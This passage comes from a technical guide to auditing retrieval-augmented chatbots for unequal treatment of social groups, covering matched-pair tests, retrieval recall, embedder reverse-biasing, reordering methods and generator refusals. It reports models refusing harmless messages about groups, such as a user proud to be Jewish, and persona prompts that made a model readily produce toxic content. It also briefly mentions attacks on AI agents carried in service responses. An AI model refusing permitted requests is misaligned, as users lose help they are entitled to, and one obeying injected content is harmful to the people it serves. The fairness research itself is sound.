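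The embedder may also score a document differently because of a single gendered word. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) traced how this happens in five embedders. They used 118 gender-neutral queries and documents in male, female and neutral versions. They ran an embedder on two versions of a document, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how much the similarity score changed. The difference was already present in the vectors for the gendered words, before the model combined them with the rest of the text. In most of the embedders, a few components in the last layers then carried it into the final vector.

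Retrieval components also respond to words that the query and document share. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", a document containing "partner" gets a higher score partly because it repeats the word. An auditor who compared its score with that of a version that says "husband" instead could mistake word matching for a gender preference.

The last source is the order of the documents. If two prompts contain the same five pages, but the most useful page comes first in one and last in the other, the generator may use it differently.

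### Comparing two lists

The auditor sends both queries of a matched pair to the retriever and records the top k results with their scores. Here are invented results for the two couples who asked about a birth certificate:

| Rank | "birth certificate female couple" | "birth certificate parents" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registering a birth with two mothers | Registering a birth |
| 2 | Marriage certificates for same-sex couples | Who can register a birth |
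| 3 | Registering a birth | Putting both parents on the certificate |
| 4 | Converting a civil partnership | Documents to bring |
| 5 | Fertility treatment for female couples | Deadline for registering |

The simplest comparison is the share of results that the lists A and B have in common:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

Only "Registering a birth" appears in both, so the overlap is 1/5. It has also dropped from first place to third. To take rank into account, the auditor can calculate the overlap for the first result, the first two, and so on, and average the five figures. Here they are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which average 0.16.

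Low overlap shows only that the lists differ. The page about two mothers should appear for the first couple and not the second. To find out whether one list is worse, someone who knows the rules writes down which pages each couple needs, before seeing any results. Suppose each needs four: the rules for their kind of family, the general page on registration, the list of documents and the deadline. The auditor then calculates recall, the share of needed pages that the search found:

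recall at k = (needed pages in the top k) / (all needed pages)

The female couple's list has two of the four relevant pages, a recall of 50%, and the other list has all four. The missing pages cover documents and deadlines. Both couples need that information, so leaving it out of the reply harms the female couple.

Almost any change in wording will change some of the retrieved results, so the test needs a control. Besides changing "husband" to "wife", the auditor should make edits unrelated to the groups being compared, such as adding that the writer is left-handed. If these edits change the results just as much, the retriever is sensitive to wording in general. Recall may still fall more for one group, so the auditor should also compare recall across groups.

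In the table, the chatbot wrote two quite different queries, so the auditor should repeat the test with fixed queries that differ only in the group word. If the gap disappears, the query writer caused it. If it remains, the cause is the embedder, the reranker or the collection. To test the collection, the auditor can check whether it contains the missing pages.

### Does a changed list explain a changed answer?

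Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how often demographic details alter the search results and the final output. They asked three small language models to classify the sentiment of 100 texts as positive, negative or neutral. For each text, the system also retrieved four comments from a collection of about 140,000 reader comments from news sites, which people had labelled as toxic or not. They then repeated the test with each of 21 demographic descriptions added to each text, which gave 2,100 pairs.

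The number of toxic comments among the four results changed in 599 pairs, or 28.52%. The final classification changed in 17.95% of pairs for Mistral-7B, 30.19% for Llama-3.2-3B and 33.00% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B. Race accounted for the largest share of changes at both stages, followed by sexual orientation, gender and age. Oliveira and colleagues infer from this matching order that bias introduced during retrieval is the main cause of the changes in the final output.

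The order has a simpler explanation. The texts came from *METAL* (2023), a framework for testing language models, which uses 21 descriptions: ten of race, five of sexual orientation, three of gender and three of age. If Oliveira and colleagues used the same mix, race would account for about 48% of changes even if every description had the same effect. Its actual share of the retrieval changes was 47%. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a different ranking:

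| Description added | Pairs | Pairs with a changed toxic count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 500 | 173 | 34.6% |
| Race | 1,000 | 282 | 28.2% |
| Gender | 300 | 80 | 26.7% |
| Age | 300 | 47 | 15.7% |

(The published shares leave 17 of the 599 changes unassigned.)

The three models' results are also hard to explain by retrieval alone. All three used the same retriever, but Nemotron's classifications changed almost twice as often as Mistral's. The toxic count differed between versions in 599 pairs. Mistral's classifications changed in only 377 pairs overall, so they stayed the same in at least 222 of those 599. Nemotron's changed in 693 pairs, including at least 94 with the same toxic count in both versions, although the comments themselves may have differed.

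The generator also received the demographic description, so it could have reacted to that directly. A run without retrieval would have tested this, but the study did not include one. *METAL* did test models without retrieval, and Oliveira and colleagues describe its failure rates on sentiment as comparable to their own.

A change in the toxic count doesn't necessarily indicate harm either. The measure counts a rise from one toxic comment to two the same as a fall from two to one, so it doesn't show that any group got worse documents. The collection may explain many of the changes. Its comments came from the Civil Comments platform, where Reichert and colleagues found that comments mentioning an identity were toxic about twice as often as others. A query containing the word "gay" will tend to retrieve comments about gay people, and more of those will be toxic. That would be a serious fault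 in a chatbot that searches an online forum, but one that searches official guidance would find few such comments.

Oliveira and colleagues also propose a Retriever Robustness Score, which adds the average distance between the two sets of documents to the share of toxicity labels that differ. They suggest that an answer becomes likely to change when the score reaches 1.31. But this threshold is the upper quartile of scores for pairs whose answer did not change, so a quarter of those pairs exceed it. The upper quartile for all 2,100 pairs is the same to four decimal places, so the threshold shows little sign of separating changed answers from unchanged ones.

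The study shows that a short demographic description often changes which documents this retriever finds. To show that the retriever caused the changed answers, researchers would need to change the documents while keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

### Kim and colleagues' 120 embedders

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, changed the retriever deliberately and measured how far the answers moved. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the general name for systems that give a generator retrieved documents.)

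They used two kinds of question with more than one acceptable answer. The 145 gender test questions each asked for the name of a public figure, such as a famous athlete known for breaking records. The 200 political test questions each offered a liberal and a conservative answer. One measure of bias applied to documents and answers alike:

b = average of (b₁ − b₂) over all questions

For gender, b₁ is 1 if the text is about a woman, and b₂ is 1 if it is about a man. For politics, b₁ is 1 if the text expresses conservative views, and b₂ is 1 if it expresses liberal ones. A gender score of −1 means that every text was about a man, and 1 means that every text was about a woman. A politics score of −1 means that every text was liberal, and 1 means that every text was conservative.

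The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers started with GTE-base, a small embedder with 109 million parameters, and trained it to prefer documents about women or with conservative views.
2. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the number of layers they trained, and how much of the original embedder they blended back in. This produced 60 embedders for each kind of question, 120 in all.
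3. For each kind of question, they chose 20 embedders that covered the full range of bias.
4. They connected each of these to six language models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. This made 240 systems, each of which retrieved one document per question.

Without retrieved documents, all six models named men far more often than women, with scores from −0.51 to −0.67. The original embedder was less biased, with a score of −0.25, but adding it hardly helped, and the complete systems still scored from −0.51 to −0.66.

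As the embedder's bias changed, the system's bias followed it in roughly a straight line:

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the bias of the complete system, E is the bias of the documents the embedder retrieves, and L is the bias of the language model without documents. The sensitivity, s, is how much R changes per unit change in E. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as the effect of an irrelevant document.

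The formula shows why a neutral embedder may not produce a balanced system. If E is 0, the system still has a bias of L + ε. To bring R to 0, the embedder needs a bias of

E = −(L + ε) / s

Suppose s is 0.8 and L + ε is −0.28. A neutral embedder would leave the system at −0.28, while an embedder with a bias of 0.35 towards women would bring it to zero. Kim and colleagues call this reverse-biasing. These are some of the embedder biases that balanced their systems:

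| | Gender questions | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Llama 70B | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Llama 405B | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.38 | −0.22 |

A small embedder could therefore offset the bias of a model with 405 billion parameters. The embedder also remained a good search tool. On standard search tests, the original embedder scored 0.526, while those that balanced the gender questions scored from 0.519 to 0.528 and those that balanced the political questions scored from 0.481 to 0.526.

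Two methods that needed less computation worked less well. Shifting each query's vector towards the word "female" balanced the answers but cut the search score to 0.42 or less. Picking at random from the top few documents had no noticeable effect, because most of the top eight were biased in the same direction.

The extra term ε is larger than the term "noise" suggests. For Llama 405B on gender questions, L was −0.57 and the balancing value of E was 0.32, so ε must be at least 0.25 if s is at most 1. An auditor therefore has to run the complete system with several embedders to fit the line, because measuring the embedder and the language model separately and putting the results into the formula won't predict the system's bias.

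### A correction for one generator and one task

The table also supports the objection that a reverse-biased embedder corrects only the system it was built for. The political embedder that balanced Mistral had a bias of 0.53, so roughly three quarters of the documents it retrieved were conservative. Llama 405B needs an embedder bias of only 0.04 and responds more strongly to documents, so using the same embedder with it would push the answers well to the right. Even with one generator, gender and political questions may need different embedders. In further tests, Qwen 2 7B was so politically biased, and responded so weakly to documents, that no embedder could balance it.

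The wording of the prompt may also matter. For political questions, Kim and colleagues told the models to answer from the retrieved text. Removing that instruction would probably reduce the documents' influence.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for choosing the right embedder before deployment. They reply that builders usually keep the same components for some time and can choose an embedder for each system. They also tested whether the correction still works when the collection changes, using small collections with equal numbers of documents from each side and then varying the balance. The embedder that had worked best remained the best after small shifts, but the straight-line relation did not hold for an embedder with an extreme reverse bias.

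This is a reasonable defence for a system that rarely changes, provided the builder repeats the test whenever the generator, prompt or task changes. But balance is a sensible aim only for questions with several equally good answers. A woman asking how to register a birth needs the correct pages, and an embedder that prefers documents about women in general might retrieve worse ones. A chatbot that displays its sources would also show users the skewed selection.

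### FARO and the position of documents

Kim and colleagues retrieved one document at a time, whereas most chatbots use several. Zhao and colleagues extended the formula to k documents:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L + ε

E₁ is the average bias of the documents in the first position across all questions, and w₁ is the influence of that position on the answer. To estimate the weights, Zhao and colleagues split each collection into two groups, such as biographies of men and of women, and controlled how often each position held a document from each group. With five documents and three settings per position, this gave 243 combinations. They measured the system's bias for each combination and fitted the weights by linear regression.

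They then tested the formula on combinations they had left out of the fitting. For political questions, it explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in bias. For gender questions, it explained about 99% with two documents, but only 40% for Gemma 2 9B with five. The weights differed between models. Llama's were largest for the earliest documents on both kinds of question. Qwen 2.5 7B's were even across documents for politics but larger for later documents for gender. With five documents, some of the gender weights were negative, which means that a biography of a woman in one of those positions made the model slightly less likely to choose a woman.

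Their method, FARO, uses these weights to choose and order the documents without retraining the embedder. It gives document i an adjusted score for each position p:

adjusted score = relevance − (μ/N) × w_p × a_i

Here a_i is 1 for a document about a woman and −1 for one about a man, N is the number of questions, and μ sets the direction and strength of the correction. Suppose μ/N is −0.1, the first position has a weight of 0.5 and the second has a weight of 0.1. A woman's biography has a relevance of 0.80 and a man's has 0.83:

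| | Score in first place | Score in second place |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's biography | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Man's biography | 0.78 | 0.82 |

FARO puts the woman first because that gives a total of 1.67, compared with 1.59 for putting the man first. It finds the best arrangement for every question at each of 81 values of μ, then selects the value with the highest total relevance among those that keep the predicted bias between −0.1 and 0.1.

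These are the measured results with five documents. Relevance is 1 if FARO keeps the five most relevant of 20 candidates and 0 if it picks the five least relevant:

| | Bias before | Bias after | Relevance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political questions** | | | |
| Llama | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| Gemma | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.000 |
| Mistral | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.893 |
| Qwen | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.877 |
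| **Gender questions** | | | |
| Llama | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.988 |
| Gemma | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.972 |
| Mistral | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.912 |
| Qwen | −0.48 | −0.09 | 0.953 |

The measured bias fell within the target range in 17 of 24 cases, which covered all four models, both kinds of question, and lists of two, three and five documents. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, kept slightly more relevance in most cases but found no solution for Qwen's political answers with three or five documents.

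Gemma's scores need a correction for refusals, which count as zero bias. With five documents, Gemma refused 53.6% of the gender questions before FARO changed the order. On the questions it answered, its bias was −0.42 / 0.464, or about −0.90, which means it chose the man about 95% of the time. Llama refused none and chose the man 83% of the time, so Gemma had the stronger preference even though its score was closer to zero. The results do not include refusal rates after the reordering, so some of Gemma's improvement could come from additional refusals.

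FARO needs a group label for every document, and its formula covers only two groups. Once the builder has chosen μ, the system can handle each new question separately, but the answers will balance only if users ask a mix of questions similar to the test's. The instruction to answer from the retrieved text probably gave the documents more influence than they would have in some chatbots.

### Gaps that cancel out

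An average close to zero can also hide gaps in opposite directions. A system might favour women in questions about human rights and men in questions about actors. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this by asking the system which of two people, a man and a woman, fitted a question. Both did, so the correct reply was "both". They measured how much more often the system named only the man than only the woman.

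On five of the nine topics studied, the gaps averaged −0.04 percentage points when positive and negative gaps could cancel out, and 1.75 points when their signs were ignored. These gaps are small, but the usual average, which keeps the signs, would have hidden them.

To reduce the gender gaps, Park and colleagues trained a separate version of the reranker for each topic. They gave the generator one document at a time and recorded which person it named. If the system favoured men on a topic, they trained the reranker to prefer documents that led the generator to name the woman. A penalty kept the new scores close to the old ones so that the search would still find relevant documents. The average size of the gap fell by 51% on the original dataset and by 40% on a second one, with accuracy almost unchanged. A single reranker trained on all topics did less well because it learned the correction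 that most topics needed.

Their measurements also show that good retrieval for a group does not guarantee good answers. On eight of the nine topics in the first dataset, the search was more likely to find the woman's Wikipedia article than the man's, but the system still favoured the man on four of the nine.

### Repairing a search that finds worse pages

Reverse-biasing, FARO and the topic rerankers all change which people or opinions a system favours. None of these studies tested whether users from different groups find the pages they need. If users from some groups don't, the builder should start with the cause that the recall test identified.

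If the collection has no page about registering a birth with two mothers, someone has to write one, because changing the search can't help. If the page exists but the query left out "wife", the builder can change the instructions for writing queries. If the page still ranks too low with a good query, the builder can edit the page to include the words users type, or combine the embedder with a keyword search, which helps with rare terms but not with alternative spellings.

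Adjusting the embedder's internal values is a more experimental option. Chen and colleagues added a correction to the vectors for individual words, which shrank the score differences between male and female documents whichever direction they applied it in. They could not tell whether this had removed a gender preference or just added noise. By applying the correction in the last layers, they could make the embedder favour either gender. But the components they changed also match words between queries and documents, so the change could damage ordinary searches. It could also harm searches in which gender should matter, such as those about pregnancy or ovarian cancer.

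After any repair, the builder should measure recall again for every group, including those that had no problem before. For example, adding a page about two mothers might push the page about documents out of another couple's top five results.

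## Testing the generation stage

If both messages in a matched pair reach the generator with equally good documents and one still gets a worse reply, the auditor tests the generator alone. The auditor gives it the same documents for both messages, turns off the filters and compares the drafts.

### Running the test

In a live chatbot, changing the message x can also change the documents, because the reply is y ~ M(T(x, R_k(x))). The test replaces the search results R_k(x) with a fixed set of documents D:

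y_A ~ M(T(x_A, D)) and y_B ~ M(T(x_B, D))

Any consistent difference between the replies then comes from how the generator responds to the changed words.

For the two couples who asked about a birth certificate, D should contain every page that either couple needs, in the same order for both. If the auditor used only the pages found for the woman with a husband, the other woman's reply might be worse because the rules for two mothers were missing. The standing instructions, model version and settings should match the live chatbot's, since they can affect the replies. For example, an instruction to avoid sensitive subjects could cause refusals. Repeating the test without documents shows whether the gap between the replies depends on them.

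Some drafts may be harmful, so the auditor turns the filters off only in a test environment. The live input filter would block some of the test messages, so a gap found in this test doesn't always affect users.

The auditor should score each draft separately for helpfulness, tone, stereotypes and refusal. To score helpfulness, the auditor can list the facts a good reply must contain and count how many appear. Suppose the generator includes 80% of those facts whenever it answers, but refuses 10% of the messages from group B and none from group A. Counting refusals as zero, the average is 80% for A and 72% for B, a gap the auditor would miss by scoring only the answers.

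Sentiment analysis is a poor test for stereotyping because a flattering stereotype would raise a chatbot's score. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing in text written by language models, but a sentiment analysis rated the models' text as more positive than text written by people.

### Refusals by the generator and blocks by a filter

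With the filters off, any refusal comes from the generator. In the live chatbot, the auditor can usually tell the two apart from the stage log:

| What happened | Generator's draft in the log | Final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocked the message | None | Stock refusal |
| Output filter blocked an answer | An answer | Stock refusal |
| Generator refused | A refusal | The same refusal |
| Generator refused and output filter blocked the refusal | A refusal | Stock refusal |

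The last case can occur if the draft repeats the word that triggers the filter. Turning off the output filter would then replace one refusal with another.

If the generator runs on another company's servers, the log should also include any error code or stop reason the service returns, in case that company's filter intervened. Auditors can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers.

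*Dialect vs Demographics* ran Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B locally, and only Gemma refused any prompts. Because the model ran locally, these refusals probably came from the generator itself, though the paper attributes many of them to "safety filters". Changing "White" to "Black" in a one-line user profile raised Gemma's probability of refusing by 7.5 percentage points, while changing "White" to "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8 points.

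Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were explicit, such as "I cannot". The other 98% were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 evasions when the profile described a Black user, and gave the most explicit refusals, 15, when it described a White user. An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would have missed nearly all of the gap and wrongly concluded that Gemma refused the White user most often. The test messages were unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, so asking for the full prompt made some sense, but that doesn't explain why Gemma asked more often when the user was Black.

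### How often models refuse harmless messages about groups

The largest recent count comes from Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They gave 21 open-weight models prompts from four benchmarks and had two language models classify the replies. Two of the benchmarks concern social groups: ToxiGen, with about 125,000 harmless statements, and BOLD, with 7,201 openings of Wikipedia sentences. These are some of the shares that models refused:

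| | Harmless ToxiGen statements | BOLD prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.1% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.3% | 0.06% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.6% | 0% |

Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate varied between groups, which its average does not show. It refused to respond to 16.3% of the harmless statements about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a person who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

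The choice of generator therefore matters a great deal. Refusals of harmless prompts and compliance with harmful ones were almost uncorrelated across the 21 models (r = −0.03), so choosing a generator need not mean trading helpfulness for safety. However, the audit included no proprietary models, and none of the models in the table is recent.

A model's behaviour as a filter is also a poor predictor of its behaviour as a generator. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% of a sample of ToxiGen's harmless statements when *Safety-Flag* told it to flag harmful texts, but it refused fewer than 9% when Al Hasan and Biswas only asked it for a reply.

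Harmful requests test for the opposite error, in which the generator agrees to insult one group but not another. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) filled 800 request templates with the names of 41 groups to make 32,800 prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas used their own harmful prompts, and their results give little support to their conclusion that models protect disabled people less than other groups. Airavata, an Indian model, complied with 9.0% of harmful prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group, but Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer prompts about disability than about most other groups.

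### Unbalanced training dialogues

A generator can learn to treat groups differently from the conversations in its training data. An early test of this compared models that write replies with models that select them from a stored collection. Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2020), in *Does Gender Matter?*, trained one model of each kind on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. The second could return any of 500,000 stored tweets. They tested both on 300,000 matched pairs for gender and 300,000 for race, swapping words such as "he" and "she", or "this" and "dis". A classifier then marked the offensive replies:

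| Words in the message | Model that writes replies | Model that selects replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 36.8% | 21.1% |
| Female | 40.1% | 23.8% |
| Standard English | 26.1% | 12.4% |
| African American English | 27.1% | 16.4% |

Using stored replies did not prevent bias. The model that selected stored replies had a slightly smaller gender gap than the model that wrote its own, but its dialect gap was four percentage points, compared with one for the model that wrote replies. The selecting model chose replies to both versions of a message from the same stored tweets, so the gap came from how it matched messages to replies.

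Liu and colleagues point out that the builder of a retrieval chatbot can delete the biased replies. That would stop the chatbot from sending offensive text, but the way it matches replies to messages could still give one group less relevant replies.

To reduce bias in the writing model, the researchers added a copy of each relevant training exchange with the gender words swapped, then retrained the model. The gender gap in offensive replies fell from 3.3 percentage points to 1.5. A similar change for dialect left no significant gap. These results suggest that unbalanced training dialogues caused much of the original difference.

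Their second repair penalized the model for representing paired words differently:

L = L_original + k Σ ‖e_w − e_w′‖

Here L_original is the usual training loss, e_w and e_w′ are the vectors for a word and its counterpart, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The offence rate became 22.98% for both genders, but the model tended to give the same reply for both. A generator that cannot distinguish "husband" from "wife" could not explain the different rules for registering a second mother.

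These models are now obsolete, and replacing "very good" with words like "supafly" is a crude imitation of a dialect. The offence classifier may also have reacted to group words that the replies repeated.

### Assigned personas

Builders sometimes give a chatbot a persona, a description of the character it should adopt. This differs from a user profile, which describes the person asking.

*Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems* (Sheng, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) tested small versions of Blender and DialoGPT with 17 one-line personas, such as "I am a woman". The study checked whether the replies were offensive, agreed with insults about groups, reacted badly to statements that members of a group could do a job, or assumed a worker's gender. Blender's average pass rate was 68.3% without a persona and between 83.9% and 88.9% with one. DialoGPT also improved with every persona.

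Much of Blender's improvement came from the gender check, where its pass rate rose from 35.9% without a persona to at least 87.3% with one. When asked for a chef's name, Blender without a persona replied that it didn't know "his name". With a persona, it talked about its own poor cooking and so avoided the pronoun. On offensiveness, however, 13 of the 17 personas lowered its pass rate.

The Black persona had the lowest offensiveness score, 80.8%, compared with 92.7% without a persona. Sheng and colleagues read some of the replies and suspected that the classifier was wrong. It may have judged remarks such as "I have many black friends" as if the speaker were not Black, in which case they might offend. Consistent with this suspicion, the "African American" persona scored 90.5%, almost ten points higher, although the two descriptions cover many of the same people. Blender may also have generated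 different replies for the two personas. It would help to have Black readers judge the replies with the persona visible.

A persona can also make a chatbot more hostile and less likely to refuse requests for hostile content. In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) describe asking GPT-3.5 Turbo, in March 2023, to say negative things about countries, religions, races and other subjects. They measured separately how often it responded and how toxic its responses were. With the persona "a good person", it responded 17% of the time, with an average toxicity of 0.06 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. With the persona "a bad person", it responded 96% of the time, with an average of 0.62.

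More recent evidence suggests that the model and task matter more than the persona. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas on 16 open-weight models. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, models with personas refused 14.7% of the time on average, but the rate was 87.4% for Llama 2 13B and zero for Qwen 2.5 32B. Newer Llama and Qwen models generally refused less often, while Gemma's refusal rate rose from 0.2% for the first 7B version to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

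In some models, the persona still had a large effect. Adding one raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate on this task by 13.15 percentage points, from almost zero. Across models and tasks, models refused 14.7% of the time with the Black persona, 12.3% with the white persona and 4.2% with the able-bodied persona. The high rate for the white persona suggests that models react to racial labels in general. Some refusals may also have been objections to playing a character, since the count included replies in which a model said an AI has no personal opinions.

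### How detoxification harmed minority language

Developers also try to make generators less toxic, and the labelled data they use can carry a filter's bias into the generator. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used four methods, all based on labelled comments from Civil Comments:

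| Method | How it works | When the labels take effect |
|---|---|---|
| DAPT | Trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic comments | Before use, by changing the model's weights |
| PPLM | Uses a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal values | While GPT-2 writes |
| GeDi | Combines GPT-2's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text | While GPT-2 writes |
| Filtering | Has GPT-2 write ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic | After GPT-2 writes |

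The researchers first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(w_i | earlier tokens)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token w_i. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

They used non-toxic tweets in African American English, versions of the same tweets in what they call White-aligned English, and 1,000 non-toxic tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification should have left the perplexity of all these texts nearly unchanged, but PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 for White-aligned English and by 4.3 for the tweets that mentioned minority identities. The typical probability of a token therefore fell to about half its original value for the former and less than a quarter for the latter. DAPT and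 GeDi also raised perplexity more for African American English and identity mentions than for White-aligned English. Filtering does not affect perplexity, because it acts on finished text.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap in GPT-2's perplexity between African American English and White-aligned English. Before any detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high for African American English. At a high GeDi setting, it was almost 400 times as high, but that setting was extreme, and the main GeDi results used a much weaker one.

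In a second test, GPT-2 and the detoxified versions continued the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect. Three crowdworkers compared each pair of continuations. All four methods reduced toxicity, but quality fell more when the tweet was in African American English. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi's continuations half as often for African American English as for White-aligned English. When a tweet described confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, PPLM's continuation of the African American English version included the remark "Oh you're from Michigan".

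Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the same flaws in the training data that bias filters. Some harmless text in the dialect is labelled toxic, and the groups' names appear disproportionately in toxic text. DAPT therefore trains the model on too little harmless text in the dialect or about these groups, while the other methods steer replies away from both. Some of the overall loss of quality arose because the training data came from news comments and the tests used tweets.

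The table also shows which kinds of bias a builder can switch off. Removing the classifier from PPLM or Filtering, or the second model from GeDi, restores the original GPT-2. DAPT has no such component to remove, because it trains the effect of the labels into the weights. If a chatbot's generator has been through similar training, turning off the live filter will not undo the bias. The auditor will correctly locate the gap in the generator, even though a filter or its labels originally caused it.

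### Filtered training data in current models

Pretraining filters can have a similar effect on a larger scale. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods described in them. The methods reduced harmful content but made vulnerable groups more under-represented. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American English was often under-represented and misrepresented in open training collections. Research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* puts the dialect's share of documents in major collections as low as 0.007% to 0.18%.

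Current models still predict African American English less well than standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Their perplexity on African American English was between 2.4 times (Gemma-3-27B) and 5.1 times (a distilled DeepSeek-R1) as high as on standard English.

This is only weak evidence that filtering caused the gap. GPT-2's ratio was already about three before Xu and colleagues detoxified it. The 2026 comparison was also between real tweets and standard English versions written by Gemini, and machine-written text may be unusually predictable to language models.

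*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that the measured bias of small language models fell significantly when the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful were removed from their training data. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance about as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself mattered. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' findings, because a model can repeat fewer stereotypes about a group and still be worse at understanding its members.

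Filtering can also make later safety training less effective. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic text from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data made the initial model more toxic but also helped it represent toxicity internally. After researchers steered the model away from toxic output, it was less toxic than models trained on cleaner data.

None of these experiments trained a large chatbot model with and without a pretraining filter and compared how well the two versions served different groups. Xu and colleagues showed that the mechanism is real, but the size of its effect in current models is unknown.

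### Preference training

After pretraining, developers usually train a generator on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model undervalues a dialect, the generator can learn to avoid it. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested for this bias and found that reward models were 4% less accurate on average for African American English and often favoured standard English, according to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics*.

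Safety training does not appear to explain all dialect differences. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models gave simpler answers to questions in African American English, and that the difference was larger in an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B than in the ordinary one. However, the process that removed the safety measures may have changed the model's style in other ways. If the developer of an open-weight model has released versions from before and after preference training, an auditor can run the same matched pairs on both.

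Most chatbot builders can't repeat either kind of training, but they can choose another generator, change its instructions or persona, or try adjusting its internal values. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested the last option by adding a vector that pointed from standard English towards African American English. This lowered perplexity for the dialect by 3.5% to 13.3%, so most of the gap remained. Three native speakers on the research team compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which came from the adjusted model, and judged the adjusted model's continuation a better match for the dialect 73% of the time.

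Users don't always want a chatbot to match their dialect more closely. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites research in which African American users felt alienated both by writing tools that failed to recognize their dialect and by tools that imitated it. For a government chatbot, it is more important to test whether a question in the dialect gets as accurate and complete an answer as the same question in standard English.

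## Finding the responsible component by replacing one at a time

Testing each component alone can turn up several faults without showing which of them causes the gap in the replies. The search might find fewer pages for one group, for example, but the missing pages might not have changed the answers. To find out, the auditor returns to the whole chatbot and uses matched pairs in four ways:

1. Read the stage log to find the first component that returned something different for the two messages.
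2. Switch a component off and measure the gap again.
3. Give one message the output that a component produced for the other, then rerun the later components.
4. Replace a component's output with one that a person has checked, then rerun the later components.

Reading the log is the cheapest, but it changes nothing in the chatbot, so it can only suggest a cause.

### Reading the log for the first difference

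If both messages in a pair passed the input filter and produced the same search query, neither the filter nor the query writer treated them differently. The auditor can then move on to the search.

The first component whose output differs may not be responsible, because the difference may have no effect on the reply. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished record is not enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely happens alongside the failure. In 84.9% of the successful attacks on AI agents they examined, the malicious content had arrived in a response from a service. But 84.6% of the classified test cases used that route, so the figure does not show that such responses are a weak point. Similarly, if the search results differed in 80% of the pairs with unequal replies, this implicates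 the search only if they differed less often in the pairs with equal replies.

Readers of a log may also blame late stages too often. *POIROT* (2026) reports tests on a simulated clinical team of AI agents with deliberately inserted faults. When a fault involved the first agent, a single evaluator, run with three different models, gave exactly the right answer in 2, 0 and 1 of 60 trials. It usually blamed a later agent or reported no fault.

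One reason for this kind of error, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), is that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. A customer-service agent, for example, may decide on an improper refund one step before issuing it. In a chatbot, an output filter may issue a refusal because a poor search led to a badly worded draft.

The log can also mislead when the faulty component treats both messages alike, because the first difference then appears in a later component. Suppose the query writer drops the family details from both questions about a birth certificate and searches for "birth certificate parents". Both searches return the same five pages, none of which covers two mothers. The woman with a husband gets a full answer and the woman with a wife gets a partial one. The first difference in the log is in the generator's draft,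 even though the fault is in the query.

### Switching a component off

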